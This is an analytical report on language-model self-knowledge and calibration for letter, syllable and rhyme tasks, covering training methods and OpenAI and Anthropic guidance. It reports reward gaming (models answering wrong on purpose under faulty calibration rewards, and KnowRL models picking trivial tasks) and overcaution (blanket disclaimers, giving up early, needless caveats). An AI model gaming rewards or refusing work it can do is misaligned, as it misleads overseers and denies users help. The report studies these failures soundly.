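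A model's statement that it is bad at a task may be true without being introspective. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, distinguishes accurate self-descriptions from grounded ones, which would change if the thing they describe changed. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it says so because it was trained to. Binder and colleagues similarly say that "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" isn't introspection if the model has seen many examples of its multiplications being marked wrong, because any other model could draw the same conclusion from those examples.

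A model's ungrounded statements about its abilities go out of date. If GPT-4o had told users that it can't count letters, it would have declined questions that it could answer almost perfectly by reasoning first. The opposite mistake is just as possible, since training text now contains announcements that the strawberry problem is solved. A model that relies on them may be too confident about counting letters in other words, such as "cranberry".

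A recalled answer can even compete with one the model has just worked out. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) quotes a chain of thought in which DeepSeek-R1 spelled "strawberry" letter by letter and found r's in the third, eighth and ninth positions. It then started to recount and broke off with "But I thought strawberry has two Rs."

The results on exam questions and images fit this worry. Before any feedback, 11 of the 18 models in *LADDER* underestimated their accuracy, including all three Claude models, and so did some of the best image models. Much of the text about AI in a model's training data describes older, weaker systems, which could plausibly lead the model to underestimate itself. But companies also train assistants to sound modest, which would have the same effect, and neither study investigated the cause.

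One way to find out is to change the model's ability without changing what it has read about itself. In a similar experiment, Binder and colleagues trained a model to behave differently without telling it about the change, and its predictions about itself shifted toward the new behavior. For letters, a developer could train a model on spelling exercises that never mention language models, then ask again how well it counts letters. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 95% but its answer is still that it can't see letters, the answer comes from common claims about language models in its training data.

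### A test for blind spots

A direct test of self-reports about letters and sounds would be cheap to run. It needs a few hundred words and lines of verse, with questions about letter counts, letter positions, syllables and rhymes. For each one, the tester would do the following:

1. Ask only for a probability of being right, in a fresh conversation. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) does this by showing the question and ending the prompt with "Accuracy prediction:", so the model never gets to the answer.
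2. Ask the question itself in other conversations, ten times or so, to measure how often the model gets it right.
3. Repeat both steps with the letters spaced out, with longer and shorter words, and with and without a tool.
4. After some of the answers, offer the model the chance to withdraw. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) compares how often models withdraw wrong answers and right ones. Some of the 20 models it tested kept nearly everything, some withdrew nearly everything, and some withdrew selectively.

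The tester should collect the model's predictions separately with reasoning off and with it on. If the model can reason before it states its confidence, it will probably count the letters and base its confidence on the result. That may be a good way to run an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the model would have known that it needed to count.

The choice of words also matters, because long words tend to contain more repeated letters. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), word length alone predicted how often a letter occurred in a word 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. The researchers rebuilt their test so that each count was equally common at each length, and still had to remove two more shortcuts. Without such balancing, a model could appear to predict its own failures when it is only responding to word length.

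Changing the conditions is useful because earlier experiments give a fair idea of how accuracy should change. A well-calibrated model's confidence should change to match.

| Change | Likely effect on accuracy | What a good self-report would do |
|---|---|---|
| Longer word | Falls | Fall by a similar amount |
| Spaces between letters, immediate answer | Uncertain, often small | Change little |
| Spaces between letters, running count | Rises, especially for random strings | Rise |
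| Python available, letter question | Rises to nearly 100% if the model uses it | Rise sharply |
| Python available, syllable question | Rises little without a pronunciation dictionary | Rise little |
| "Cranberry" instead of "strawberry" | May fall, since the answer is less famous | Fall slightly |

The two rows about Python are the most revealing. A model that has learned only that tools improve its accuracy will raise its confidence for both letters and syllables. One that accurately judges its limits will raise it mainly for letters, because code can count letters exactly but has no direct access to how a word sounds.

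Many models will probably fail to predict which of these tasks they get wrong. In Kim and Moon's study, 22 of the 27 open models predicted that they would count 21 to 50 objects in a picture about as accurately as one to three. Zeng and colleagues added a misleading fact to a simple arithmetic problem, which changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine trials out of ten. When asked beforehand, GPT-5.5 had predicted that the added fact wouldn't change its answer.

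The tester can then calculate the Brier score and AUROC for each condition and compare them with three baselines: a constant equal to the model's average accuracy, a formula based on word length, and another model's predictions. With 300 questions per condition, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, which is small enough to detect the kind of overconfidence that other studies have found. For syllables and rhymes, the answer key should accept every standard pronunciation, or the model will lose points for being unsure when more than one answer is correct.

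A model has a blind spot if its accuracy drops sharply in some condition while its confidence stays high. If its confidence is low everywhere, including on words it always gets right, the more likely explanation is that it is repeating folklore about what models can't do. If its confidence predicts its accuracy, but no better than the word-length formula does, the developer may as well use the formula.

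## Training models to report their own reliability

Language models learn to guess partly because the tests developers use to compare them reward guessing. If training rewarded accurate confidence as well as right answers, a model might learn to give a low probability for a syllable count it is likely to get wrong. Several research groups have trained models this way on mathematics, science and factual questions, though apparently not yet on letters or sounds.

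### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a 25% chance of counting a line's syllables correctly, a guess earns a quarter of a point on average and "I don't know" earns zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some credit, but possibly less than it gives a passable answer with invented facts.

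Their remedy is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which seems to be a mistake, since that is the penalty for t = 2/3.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. With a 60% chance, it loses an average of 0.6 points, so it should decline to answer.

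For the earlier syllable-counting model, which gets 95% of 50 easy lines right and 25% of 50 hard ones, the expected total scores are:

| Grading | Answers every line | Declines the hard lines |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 60 | 47.5 |
| Penalty with t = 0.75 | −60 | 40 |

Some school exams have used similar penalties, including older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold so that the same model can do well at every threshold, by declining more often when t is 0.9 than when it is 0.5. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the penalty, since a separate test of honesty would have little influence beside dozens of tests that reward guessing. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame accuracy-based tests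 for unwarranted guessing. *I-CALM* (2026) applies the idea without retraining, by stating the payoffs in the prompt.

Published criticism has been fairly mild. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports penalizing errors but credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should refuse to classify an input. It also recommends reporting results separately for each kind of problem. Otherwise, a good overall score could hide the fact that a model declines letter questions it would get right and guesses at syllables.

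The more serious concern is that a model with inaccurate confidence doesn't decline in the right places. A model that is 90% confident in every line in the example will answer them all and lose 60 points, however clear the instructions are. This concern is realistic because Barkan and colleagues found that models acted sensibly on their stated probabilities but that the probabilities were wrong. A penalty in the instructions encourages a model to use its estimates of its own reliability, but if those estimates are poor, training has to improve them.

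### Letter counting as a "poor model" error

Kalai and colleagues sort errors by cause. Someone's birthday is an arbitrary fact, so a model that hasn't learned it can only guess or decline. A letter count follows a rule. They classify mistakes like miscounting the letters in "DEEPSEEK" as "poor model" errors, which happen when a model can't represent the rule or hasn't learned it well. Their evidence is that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts letters by spelling the word out, while DeepSeek-V3, which probably had similar training data, doesn't. They mention tokens as one obstacle that reasoning overcomes.

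If they are right, "I don't know" is usually a poor response to a question about letters, because the model could work out the answer by spelling the word first or running a program. Their scoring has no category for either step, and they acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every useful response. Low confidence about letters is more useful as a signal to take one of these steps than as a reason to give up.

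### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that scored well. Developers of reasoning models typically give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing just as the tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer, and subtracted the Brier score for that one question:

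$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model's chance of being right is p and it reports exactly p, its average reward is p², so it gains by answering better as well as by reporting honestly. With a 60% chance of being right, an honest report gives an average reward of 0.36, and a claim of 90% gives 0.27.

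The separate point for a right answer is essential. Without it, an answer given with an honest 60% confidence would average −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score 0, the best possible result. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to exploit this. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to practically zero on every dataset.

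The researchers also tried keeping the point for a right answer but doubling the Brier penalty. The average reward for an honest report is then p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half, so the model does better by answering those questions wrong on purpose. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about a set of paragraphs, from which the researchers had sometimes removed the ones it needed.

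| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with the penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With these faulty rewards, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Penalizing overconfidence too heavily on letter questions could likewise produce a model that says it can't count letters and stops trying. The damage is hard to predict from one dataset, since the doubled penalty did no harm on one collection of math problems but reduced accuracy to almost nothing on another.

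RLCR turns out to be a close relative of the threshold scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A model that states a confidence of c is in effect willing to answer at every threshold below c and to decline at every threshold above it. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the threshold scores, with any non-negative weights, gives a reward that never favors deliberate errors. If the weight on threshold t is 2(1−t), which counts low thresholds more, the sums are:

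$$\text{right: } \int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2 \qquad \text{wrong: } -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

These are exactly the RLCR rewards for a right and a wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, using similar questions with missing paragraphs. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by confidence. A value of 0.10 means the two differ by 10 percentage points on average.

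| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training, the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly on the kind of question it had practiced, and it lost very little accuracy. On other datasets its confidence was much better than before but still off by 21 points, so a model trained on letter counts may remain overconfident about rhymes. Prompting alone achieved little. Telling the model trained only for right answers to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on the practiced questions from 0.37 to 0.34.

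In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics. One version first learned from 500 worked examples of how to analyze uncertainty. This improved its calibration on other subjects, but its accuracy on those subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples and 47.8% before any training. The researchers suspect that learning from the examples made the model forget some of what it knew.

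In RLCR, the model gives its confidence after it has answered. That helps a user decide whether to trust a syllable count, but it comes too late to prompt the assistant to check a dictionary before answering. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence the model expresses while it reasons.

### Choosing before answering

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to decide before attempting a question whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. Prompting wasn't enough here either, because on 490 mathematics problems, every model they prompted, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, chose to solve more problems than it could answer correctly.

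To create the training labels, the researchers had each model attempt every question five times. For mathematics, they labeled a question "solve" if at least one attempt was right. For multiple-choice science, where lucky guesses are common, they required at least three right attempts. The mathematics rule is generous, since a model with a 20% chance of being right on each attempt would pass it about two times in three.

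They then compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example outputs, with reinforcement learning. The example outputs contained either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label, with the explanation written by the model itself or by a stronger one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own explanation and decision, and received a reward of +1 if the decision matched the label and −1 if it didn't.

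The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The decision score is macro F1, which averages the scores for "solve" and "delegate", so a model can't do well by always choosing the same one. Skill kept is the model's accuracy at answering the questions after training, as a percentage of its accuracy before.

| Training | Math: decision score | Math: skill kept | Science: decision score | Science: skill kept |
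|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Imitate labels | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Imitate own explanations | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Imitate a stronger model's explanations | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Imitating labels nearly destroyed the model's ability to solve problems, perhaps because it practiced writing only one-word responses. Its self-reports also became wrong, because the labels described what it could do before training. As training went on, its decisions on science problems matched the old labels more closely but its actual ability less closely. Yang and colleagues noticed this only because they tested every model again after training and scored its decisions against the new results.

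Reinforcement learning avoided the problem. The researchers compared labels on individual mathematics and programming questions before and after training, to check that stable averages didn't hide gains on some questions and losses on others. Training changed 4.5% of the labels, less than the roughly 5.4% that would have changed if an unchanged model had repeated the five attempts.

Gentler forms of supervised training preserved more skill but still produced worse decisions than reinforcement learning. One of them, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It kept 99% to 100% of the skill, but in a separate comparison its decision scores were 0.51 to 0.73, while reinforcement learning scored 0.66 to 0.85 with the same models and subjects.

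Reinforcement learning can fail if the model starts out overconfident. The method learns by comparing better and worse responses to the same question, but the larger Qwen3 models chose "solve" nearly every time, which left little to compare. Yang and colleagues therefore began with the questions on which 16 tries produced both decisions. For the 4-billion-parameter model, that was 183 of the 2,260 mathematics problems. Without this warm-up, the 8-billion-parameter model chose "solve" for 484 of the 490 test problems and scored 0.49, compared with 0.77 after the warm-up. A model that is certain of every letter count would probably need a similar warm-up.

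### Judging the topic or the question

The mathematics problems came from three sources, ranging from school arithmetic to hard competition problems. A model could make good decisions by recognizing the source, without judging the individual problem. Yang and colleagues tested for this by shuffling each model's decisions among problems from the same source. If the models had relied only on the source, their scores would have stayed the same, but the scores fell by 3 to 10 percentage points.

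So the models did learn something about individual problems. However, most of the 4-billion-parameter model's advantage over chance came from telling the sources apart. It scored 0.80, compared with about 0.47 for random decisions, and shuffling removed at most 10 points of that difference. The equivalent for letters and sounds would be a model that reports 70% confidence in every letter count and 40% in every syllable count.

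The same model also did well on a mathematics benchmark it hadn't trained on, choosing to solve 91% of the easiest problems and 6% of the hardest. Transfer to other subjects was uneven. After training on science, it scored 0.78 on mathematics, almost as high as after training on mathematics. After training on mathematics, it scored only 0.51 on science, about what random decisions would get. On 722 Python problems, its score rose from 0.41 to 0.57 after mathematics training and to 0.63 after science training.

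Moran and Whiting had found that untrained models mostly detect which questions are hard for language models in general. The trained Qwen3 models apparently learned more than that. On the Python problems, their decisions correlated with their own success rates even after the researchers controlled for those of another model, OLMoE (partial correlations of 0.22 to 0.32). The correlation with OLMoE's success rates, controlling for Qwen3's own, was much weaker (0.04 to 0.09). OLMoE comes from a different developer, and comparison with a more similar model would be a stricter test.

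A simpler method, checking whether a model's repeated answers agree, sometimes worked better than training. When Qwen3-4B answered each science question five times, using the agreement between its answers to judge their reliability scored 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the trained model. On mathematics, agreement scored 0.78 and the trained model 0.80. Measuring agreement takes little compute for letter counts because the answers are so short, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that it can miss errors a model makes consistently. GPT-5 Chat made such an error when it repeatedly claimed that "blueberry" has three b's.

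The trained 4-billion-parameter model also wrote about 150 tokens up to and including each mathematics decision. Spelling out a word and counting its letters usually takes fewer, so for a single word, counting makes more sense than deliberating about the count.

### KnowRL

Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, tried to improve a model's self-knowledge without an answer key. The model first invents tasks it considers feasible or infeasible for itself. It then judges eight times whether each task is feasible, and the reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority. If it calls a task feasible six times out of eight, the reward is 0.75.

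Over 30 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a self-consistency test rose from 33.6% to a peak of 43.1%, and Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 39.2% to 48.3%. The paper's 28% figure for Llama's gain is relative to its starting score, and the absolute gain is 9.5 percentage points. On SelfAware, an outside collection of answerable and unanswerable questions, the models' F1 scores rose by 6 to 7 points.

The reward never depends on whether the model can do the task. A model that wrongly judges all eight times that it can count syllables gets the full reward. The self-consistency test has the same weakness, since it compares the model's judgments only with each other. SelfAware has an answer key, but a question nobody can answer is different from one this model gets wrong. One of Qwen's "infeasible" tasks was to extract social security numbers from customers' emails, which a model might be able to do but refuse.

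Kale and Dhami also found the models gaming the reward with tasks that were too simple or too complicated, or that contained words such as "video", which made a text-only model immediately agree with itself. They filtered out these tasks. The listed settings for the eight judgments are puzzling because they include a temperature of 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token every time. The eight judgments should then be nearly identical and the reward almost always close to 1. The paper compares the trained models only with their untrained versions, so it is hard to tell how much the agreement reward contributed. Training on letters doesn't need to rely on agreement, because a program can supply the right answers.

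### A proposed recipe for letters

The recipe below is a proposal that combines these findings. Nobody appears to have tested it on letters or sounds.

1. **Generate questions with a program.** Take ordinary words, names, misspellings and random strings, and ask for letter counts, word lengths and letter positions. The program computes every answer. Each type of question should include many that the model nearly always gets right and many that it usually gets wrong.
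2. **Measure the success rate.** Ask each question 20 times under each condition the assistant will work in: answering at once, spelling out first, and using Python.
3. **Train the stated confidence toward that rate.** In a separate prompt, show the question and the condition and ask for a probability before any attempt. Reward the model with −(q − s)², where q is its stated confidence and s is the measured rate.
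4. **Hold out whole task types.** For example, train on counts and lengths, then test on finding a letter's position and writing words backwards.
5. **Measure again after every change to the model or its tools,** and replace the old success rates.

Suppose the model counts the r's in "cranberry" correctly in 14 of 20 immediate answers, so s is 0.7. The penalty is then 0.0625 for stating 95% confidence and zero for stating 70%. The model can't raise this reward by answering badly, because the developer has already measured the rate. With Python, the rate for the same word might be close to 1, so the model has to learn to report different confidence with and without it.

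Twenty tries give only a rough estimate of the model's success rate. If the true rate is 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 11 points. Those errors largely cancel out over thousands of questions, so a developer with a limited budget should add more words before adding more tries per word. Using the rate also avoids the generous labels Yang and colleagues used for mathematics, which would count a letter question as solvable if the model got it right once in five tries.

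The first step mixes easy and hard questions to prevent blanket disclaimers. If half the questions have a success rate of 95% and half have a rate of 25%, a model that always reports 60% is off by 35 points every time and loses about 0.12 per question. If nearly all the letter questions in training were hard, a model could earn almost full marks by always saying "I'm not good at counting letters."

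To protect the model's skill, the developer should use reinforcement learning and mix in ordinary letter questions, rewarding right answers. The developer still needs to update the success rates during training, because even practice at estimating confidence can change how well the model spells. If accuracy drops on letters or on unrelated tasks, the developer has reason to stop and lower the share of confidence questions.

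The shuffling test can show whether the model's confidence depends on the individual question or only on the type of question and the length of the word. The developer would shuffle the stated confidences among questions of the same type about words of the same length, then recalculate the Brier score. If the score hardly changes, the model has learned only that certain tasks and long words are hard.

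A new tokenizer can change the measured rates, and a model that loses access to Python would no longer be justified in being nearly certain about letters. The prompt should therefore list the tools that are currently working, and the model should have to answer some training questions without Python.

### Why letters suit this better than meter

A program can produce any number of letter questions with exact answers, including questions about random strings that nobody has written about before. For syllables and rhymes, it has to rely on a pronunciation dictionary, and an incomplete entry teaches the model the wrong confidence. If the dictionary lists "family's" only with three syllables, a model that always answers two will be marked wrong every time and learn to expect failure, even though two is a reasonable count. Tan and colleagues likewise warn that grading errors can affect a model's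 confidence.

A developer can reduce this problem by training only on words whose dictionary entries all agree on the number of syllables. The training questions would then underrepresent words on which people disagree, so the developer should report results for those words separately. Training on words like "fire" would need a different reward that gives full marks for saying that both one and two syllables are acceptable.

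No comparable program exists for meter, because the stress on a word depends on the line around it. Poems in a known, regular meter could provide approximate answers, but poets depart from their meter on purpose, and a model may have memorized published discussions of the famous poems. Experts could mark the stresses in new lines by hand. A few hundred marked lines would be too few to train on but enough to test whether confidence learned on letters and syllables carries over to meter. Judging by RLCR's results on other datasets, it would carry over only in part.

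## When to answer, flag, check or decline

When an assistant might miscount a word's letters or misplace the stresses in a line, it can answer outright, answer with a flag (a warning that the answer may be wrong), check first, or decline. The best choice depends on how likely a mistake is, how much it would harm the user, and whether the assistant can check its answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules relevant to this choice, and some of OpenAI's examples involve counting syllables.

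### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The first draft, from May 2024, already had "Express uncertainty" and "Use the right tool for the job" among its defaults, which OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
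2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

Flagging uncertainty therefore makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer less bad. Choosing between flagging and answering outright also requires knowing how far apart these outcomes are, which a ranking doesn't show. OpenAI adds the rule of thumb that the assistant should mention its uncertainty when doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The warning should be more explicit the less certain the answer is and the more harm a mistake could do.

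When the assistant isn't confident enough, OpenAI wants it to use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't give a confident answer. If the doubtful detail isn't essential, the assistant should leave it out. For example, an assistant that praises a user's poem doesn't need to add that the third line has eleven syllables.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an unrhymed poem with exactly 9 or 13 syllables in each line. OpenAI approves of a reply that calls the poem a first pass and suggests double-checking the syllables. It marks the same reply without the caveat as a violation.

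Another example is a user's haiku, "10:30 pm, hotel room, mcrib fries & mcflurry". OpenAI expects the assistant to mention that it doesn't follow the 5-7-5 pattern, and treats leaving this out as flattery. To notice the problem, a model has to count syllables that the spelling hardly shows, because "10:30 pm" has five syllables but only two letters. The whole poem has 15 syllables, so dividing the lines differently wouldn't bring it to the traditional 17.

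A third pair of examples concerns MD5 hashes, 32-character strings that a program computes from a text. OpenAI lets the assistant recall the hash of "hello", which appears all over the web, but wants it to recommend a dedicated tool for the hash of "gremlin". "Strawberry" and "cranberry" differ in a similar way, because only the letter count for "strawberry" is famous. But a model can't realistically compute a hash without a tool, whereas it can spell out "cranberry" and count the letters, so sending the user to a tool for that would be too cautious.

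OpenAI also discourages giving up early. For a hard competition math problem, it counts answering "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but making several honest attempts and then admitting failure as only a minor issue.

The context of a conversation can override the guideline to express uncertainty, but only an explicit instruction can override the stronger rule against factual errors. If a user asks for just a number, the assistant can reasonably drop the warning, but it should still try to get the number right.

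OpenAI has since revised the Spec. An update on August 18, 2026 removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In October, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

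The approach seems to have stayed much the same, although some examples may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with an earlier version and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The forest poem has a related weakness, because OpenAI stipulates that the model is highly uncertain about the syllables, but a model that miscounts them may not be uncertain at all.

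Models also don't always follow the rules. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 of the developers' published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Tests like these cover many kinds of behavior, so a model could score well and still leave out a warning about syllables.

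### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is its constitution for Claude, which, as Mowshowitz notes, emphasizes character and virtue where OpenAI relies on rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, acknowledging when it is uncertain or doesn't know something and expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. By that standard, a model that nearly always counts letters correctly also shouldn't routinely apologize for being bad at it.

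Anthropic has also given much more specific instructions in its system prompts, the text a developer places before every conversation. In early 2025, the published prompt for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the Claude apps told the model to number each letter when asked to count letters, and to answer only after finishing the count. The published prompts for the Claude 4 models, released that May, no longer contained the instruction. When a programmer tested Claude models without a system prompt in August 2025, the models still wrote out the letters, so Anthropic may have trained the habit into them and no longer needed the instruction.

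An instruction like this has an advantage over "check when unsure" because it depends on the type of question, not on the model's confidence. Even a model that is certain of a wrong count will number the letters. However, the developer has to foresee each type of question. The Claude 3.7 instruction covered counting words, letters and characters, but not rhyme or meter.

### How people respond to warnings

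A warning is useful only if people act on it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a mock AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

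This is encouraging, but people have good reason to be careful about medical questions, and the participants used the engine only briefly. Someone who reads the same warning under every poem for a year will probably stop noticing it.

People also find warnings annoying. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to give fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, citing user feedback. Two months earlier, it had shortened another model's default thinking time because it "observed users prefer faster responses". So users notice both flags and the delay from checks. An irritating caveat can still be useful, but OpenAI's notes on the updates include no data, so they don't show how often the caveats had prevented a mistake.

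### A worked example

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user and an unflagged error loses 3. A flag reduces the loss from an error to 1, because the user may catch the mistake, but it makes a right answer worth 0.1 less, because the user has to read the warning and may recheck for nothing. Checking subtracts 0.05, and declining scores 0. These values are invented, but they rank the outcomes in the same order as OpenAI does.

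If p is the chance that an immediate answer is right and q is the chance after a check, the average scores are:

| Response | If right | If wrong | Average | With p = 70%, q = 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer outright | 1 | −3 | 4p − 3 | −0.20 |
| Answer with a flag | 0.9 | −1 | 1.9p − 1 | 0.33 |
| Check, then answer | 0.95 | −3.05 | 4q − 3.05 | 0.67 |
| Check, then answer with a flag | 0.85 | −1.05 | 1.9q − 1.05 | 0.72 |
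| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 70% accuracy, answering without a flag or a check is worse than declining. Flagging the answer as possibly wrong makes it worth giving, and checking it is better still. Doing both is slightly better than checking alone, because 7% of checked answers are still wrong.

The best choice changes where two averages are equal. A flagged answer beats a plain one when 1.9p − 1 is greater than 4p − 3, which means p is below about 95%. A flagged answer beats declining when p is above about 53%. A plain answer beats declining only when p is above 75%, the threshold for a 3-point penalty under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues.

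Checking is often worthwhile. Each percentage point of extra accuracy adds 0.04 to the score of a plain answer, so a check that lowers the score by 0.05 has to raise accuracy by only 1.25 points to make up for it. If a long wait for the user increases that penalty to 0.5, the check has to raise accuracy by 12.5 points. Some checks, such as recounting a misspelled version of the word, lower the score without improving accuracy.

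#### When users ignore the flag

The example assumes that a flag cuts the cost of an error from 3 to 1. If some users ignore the flag, an error costs them the full 3 points. Let a be the share of users who act on it. The average cost of a flagged error is then 3 − 2a, and flagging beats a plain answer when:

$$a > \frac{0.1\,p}{2\,(1-p)}$$

The flag is worthwhile if at least 12% of users act on it when the model is 70% accurate, or about two thirds when it is 93% accurate. As a model improves, more of its flags are false alarms, so more users have to act on them to make flagging worthwhile. But users will probably pay less attention to flags that are usually unnecessary.

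A developer should remove flags when a new model no longer needs them. A flag on letter counts made sense for GPT-4o when it answered immediately, but it would be mostly unnecessary for a model that spells the word out first.

#### When the model doesn't know its accuracy

The model also has to estimate p itself. If it is right 70% of the time but estimates 97%, it will answer outright and score −0.2, when a flag would have scored 0.33. Models are often overconfident like this, so if they rely on their own estimates to decide when to flag, they will miss many of the answers that need it.

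Training improves those estimates, but it may help least where they matter most. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, researchers trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. On subjects unlike the training questions, the models were more confident when they gave the same answer more often, whether or not it was right. An assistant that relied on such confidence would flag a count when its answers varied, but not when it gave the same wrong count every time.

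One way around this is to flag every answer of a certain type, but that also flags answers the model usually gets right. Consider again the model that gets 95% of easy lines right and 25% of hard ones. If half the lines are hard, answering all of them outright scores −0.6 on average, flagging all of them scores 0.14, and answering the easy ones while declining the hard ones scores 0.4. A model that can tell easy lines from hard ones should therefore answer only the easy ones, but if it can't, flagging every line is better than answering every line outright.

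An assistant needs less self-knowledge to decide whether to check. With the values in this example, a reliable check that takes little effort is worth running on nearly every letter question, so the assistant only has to recognize that the question is about letters.

### Changing the stakes

A mistake in a birthday rhyme does less harm than a mistake in a legal document. In the next table, accuracy stays at 70% before a check and 93% after it, and only the harm an error does changes.

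| Response | Errors cost a tenth as much | Original values | Errors cost ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer outright | 0.61 | −0.20 | −8.30 |
| Answer with a flag | 0.60 | 0.33 | −2.37 |
| Check, then answer | 0.86 | 0.67 | −1.22 |
| Check, then answer with a flag | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When errors do little harm, a flag is worth adding only if accuracy is below 67%, so it isn't worthwhile at 70%. When errors do serious harm, a checked and flagged answer is barely better than declining. To be better than declining, a plain answer would need to be right about 97% of the time, and a flagged one about 92%.

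When the stakes are high, the quality of the check matters more than the wording of the warning. If checking with code raised accuracy to 99.9%, answering without a flag would score 0.92 even in the last column, and adding a flag would lower the score to 0.84.

### Four requests

#### A letter count with code available

Someone ordering vinyl letters for a sign reading "THE GREEN BEE CAFE" asks how many E's to buy. The assistant should run a line of code and answer "six". Spelling the sign out would also work, but code is faster and more reliable for anything longer than a word or two. A warning about tokens would be useless because the program counted characters.

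The assistant may still need to add a detail to the count. If the user typed "CAFÉ", the same line of code returns 5, because Python treats É as a different character from E. The user needs to know that the sign takes five plain E's and one É. That detail is more useful than a general disclaimer because it tells them what to order.

If the assistant can't run code, it should number the letters before answering. Declining would be hard to justify, because a current model can spell these four words reliably.

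#### A haiku for fun

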